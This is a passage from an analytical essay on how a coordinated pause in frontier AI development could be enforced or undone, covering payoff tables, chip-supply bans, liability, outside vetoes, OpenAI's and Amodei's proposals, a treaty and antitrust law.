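The threat is more believable if only one of the two other developers races to catch up. That developer gets 7, so it wants to carry out the threat, and the cheat gets 3. But the remaining developer also gets 3, and could join the cheat in paying the punisher not to race. A climate treaty that names a few punishers has the same problem, because bystanders could help pay them not to punish.

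A better punishment would hurt the cheat without restarting the race. Suppose all three developers pause while the firm that sells them chips refuses to supply the cheat for a year, which lowers the cheat's payoff by 4. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 4 a year later, so it is not worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 1/4. The other two developers still get 6, and may get more if they can buy the chips the cheat would have bought, so they have no reason to call off the ban.

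The supplier might still sell to the cheat, because the cheat would pay up to 4 above the usual price for its chips. If they settle on an extra 2, the cheat still loses more than it gained, and the threat deters cheating when the discount factor is at least 1/2. If the supplier is short of customers and settles for an extra of less than 1, cheating is profitable however patient the developers are. Nvidia has signed the White House Accord, but none of the accord's four layers calls for it to refuse a customer.

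A government could make the sale illegal, so the supplier's consent would no longer be enough. It could also bar the cheat from selling its new model. The other developers would pick up some of the cheat's customers and want the ban to continue, much as members of the Montreal Protocol gained from restricting trade with outsiders. But the customers would lose access to the best model and might press the government to lift the ban. Neither ban would do much to a company that already had enough chips and used its new model only for its own research.

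### A pause that all the developers want to end

These punishments depend on someone having cheated, and no one cheats if the developers decide together to resume.

Suppose the three developers announced their pause after several embarrassing incidents, partly to persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. A year later, the incidents are no longer in the news and investors are impatient. Each developer would now get 8 by resuming. People outside the companies would face a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which they lose 3,000, an average loss of 30.

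| | Pause continues | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | 6 | 8 |
| The three developers together | 18 | 24 |
| Outsiders | 0 | −30 |
| Everyone | 18 | −6 |

The developers gain 6 between them and outsiders lose 30. Denying chips does not help here because nobody has broken the agreement, and the supplier also wants the race to resume. Unlike the players in Ray's two-round game, the developers are not harmed by their freedom to renegotiate. That freedom harms the people who relied on the pause, including legislators who held back because of it.

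One remedy is to make the developers pay for the harm. If they bore more than a fifth of the average loss, they would lose by resuming, so they would keep the pause. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If each developer is worth 100, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything costs it an average of 1, which is less than the 2 it gains by resuming. The owners of the insolvent bank had the same reason to gamble. A legal duty to insure against at least 200 of damage each might solve this, because the premium would cancel the gain, if insurers could judge the risk.

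The other remedy is to let someone outside the companies veto an end to the pause. Ideally, that person would use the veto only when resuming development would be a mistake. If safety research during the pause had cut the outsiders' average loss from 30 to 3, for example, the developers would gain more from ending the pause than everyone else would lose. But the developers would probably say that research had made it safe to continue whether or not it had. An agreement could therefore state in advance what evidence would end the pause and let someone with no stake in the companies judge it.

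### OpenAI's proposal and the employees' letter

OpenAI has proposed limits that would loosen in roughly this way. In an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called on AI developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

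OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared number would make it harder for the companies to redefine a threshold when they reached it. But the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, which is more open to argument. The essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

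It also leaves open who could loosen the limits. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which suggests a role for outsiders. But if the developers judged one another's safeguards, each would have a reason to accept weak evidence from a rival in the hope that the rival would do the same. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* does call for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring, alongside collective action by the developers. It also says that concrete proposals on pacing will follow soon.

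Earlier, in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is not binding, so it creates no commitment that anyone would need to be released from. But if the tools gave governments a tested way to check whether a company was training a new model, companies could no longer argue that a pause would be impossible to verify.

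The signatories might also help enforce a pause, because a company cannot easily train a frontier model without its own staff knowing. It is harder to predict whether they would object if the companies jointly decided to resume, especially for those who own shares.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Companies cannot release each other from a law. Amodei outlined one in his essay of November 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

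- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain thresholds of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

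The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Their median estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which they consider generous.

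Congress would have to amend the law to relax it, which developers could lobby for but could not do on their own. The agency would have more freedom in individual cases. Lifland quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process. The agency could also choose to let a model through, and if it wanted American companies to stay ahead, it might be as reluctant to use its power to block as the thrift regulators were to close thrifts.

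The waiting period is better protected, because Amodei mentions agency discretion only for lengthening the period. If the agency could not shorten it, a company that wanted a shorter one would have to persuade Congress. Legislators can give way too, as the European Union's did when they postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

Two other parts of the outline would give outsiders some power. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei argues a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. If Congress later weakened the federal rule, states with stricter rules could keep them. Mowshowitz quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the law. People injured by a model could then sue regardless of what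 the developers and the government had agreed.

Lifland supports much of the outline, but he would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than set thresholds tied to safety. He expects that disputes over whether a model is safe enough will be unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature. A limit on computing power also helps when everyone wants to proceed. An official and a company can talk themselves into believing that a safety argument is adequate, but they have to change a numerical limit openly to exceed it. However, better algorithms can make the same computing power more dangerous, so someone must be able to lower the limit.

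AI developers already face pressure to proceed. Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes this to the need to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. It also cites findings by METR, an outside evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The more a new model speeds up research, the more a company gives up by waiting to use it.

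### A treaty between governments

An American law would not stop developers in China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

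He points to Plan S as one model. Under this draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold back superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The drafters accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but consider a race more dangerous.

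Under a treaty like this, companies could not resume by agreeing among themselves, because the governments would have to release them. But the governments could release each other. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent, even if the treaty's text rules that out. Two states would therefore have the same problem as two developers if both came to believe that superintelligence would solve their economic problems. Chip tracking would reveal a state that cheated, but it would not stop states that had openly agreed to resume.

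Requiring many members to approve any loosening would help the agreement last, since a single country that feared the technology could refuse. How much its refusal matters depends on the rules for leaving, because the United States and China would not need its consent if both could withdraw on short notice.

When Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, it cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic said the leading developers would have to take part and prove they were complying. The best-known of these agreements, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, had intrusive inspections, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States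 accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty, and the treaty's end in 2019 did not bring them back. An AI treaty could copy this by having members dismantle some of their chips, which would be harder to reverse than a promise. It would also be expensive, because the same chips run useful services. The restraint would last only until members built new chips, because they would still know how to train models.

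### Antitrust law

American antitrust law lets each developer slow down on its own, but makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown without the government. The law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay better products looks much like a cartel's promise to limit output.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Developers could argue that their case differs because they are setting a safety standard rather than suppressing competition, but that argument becomes weaker as the pause becomes broader.

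In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Parekh notes that leaders of other AI companies, including Altman and xAI's Elon Musk, endorsed his call for a slowdown within hours. Customers could argue in court that these public endorsements were an illegal agreement, though a court might consider them only separate opinions.

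The form of any legal protection affects how easily a pause could unravel. Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement, so without protection the developers could not sue a developer that cheated. But broad permission to talk would also let them meet safely to call off the pause. Barbara McCutcheon's argument about cartels applies here in reverse. If a second meeting is legally dangerous, companies may be slower to forgive a cheat or agree to resume.

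Legislators could use this by protecting only the terms that an agency had approved. The developers could agree to a pause, but would risk lawsuits if they jointly loosened it without the agency's approval. A law that imposed the slowdown directly would avoid the problem, because companies do not form a cartel by obeying a law.

### The case against a binding pause

A pause that is hard to end would be hard to end even if it were doing harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Delay may also leave people less safe in the meantime. OpenAI argues that current models give cyber defenders a temporary advantage in finding and fixing weaknesses, which they would lose if attackers outside the pause got better tools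 first.

If only some countries join a pause, developers elsewhere could overtake them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, so a binding two-year pause that left China out could put Chinese companies in the lead. An exception that let members resume if this was about to happen would help, but they could also all use the same foreign rival as an excuse to resume when they wanted to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written exceptions of this kind into their own policies.

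A joint pause could also protect the companies that happen to be ahead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on superintelligence but also credits competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. If a pause stopped newcomers from catching up, the leaders might benefit so much that they would never ask to end it, even after the danger had passed. Outsiders would then need the power to end the pause as well as to keep it in place.

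Rules written early may also target the wrong danger. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. If developers had bound themselves irrevocably in 2023, they might have spent the pause studying systems that could not yet plan or deceive, and then had less support for slowing down later, when it would have been more useful.

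An expiry date would limit such mistakes, but developers who wanted to resume would then only have to wait. A one-year pause ends unless everyone whose consent is needed renews it, whereas a pause that lasts until an outside body ends it continues if that body does nothing.
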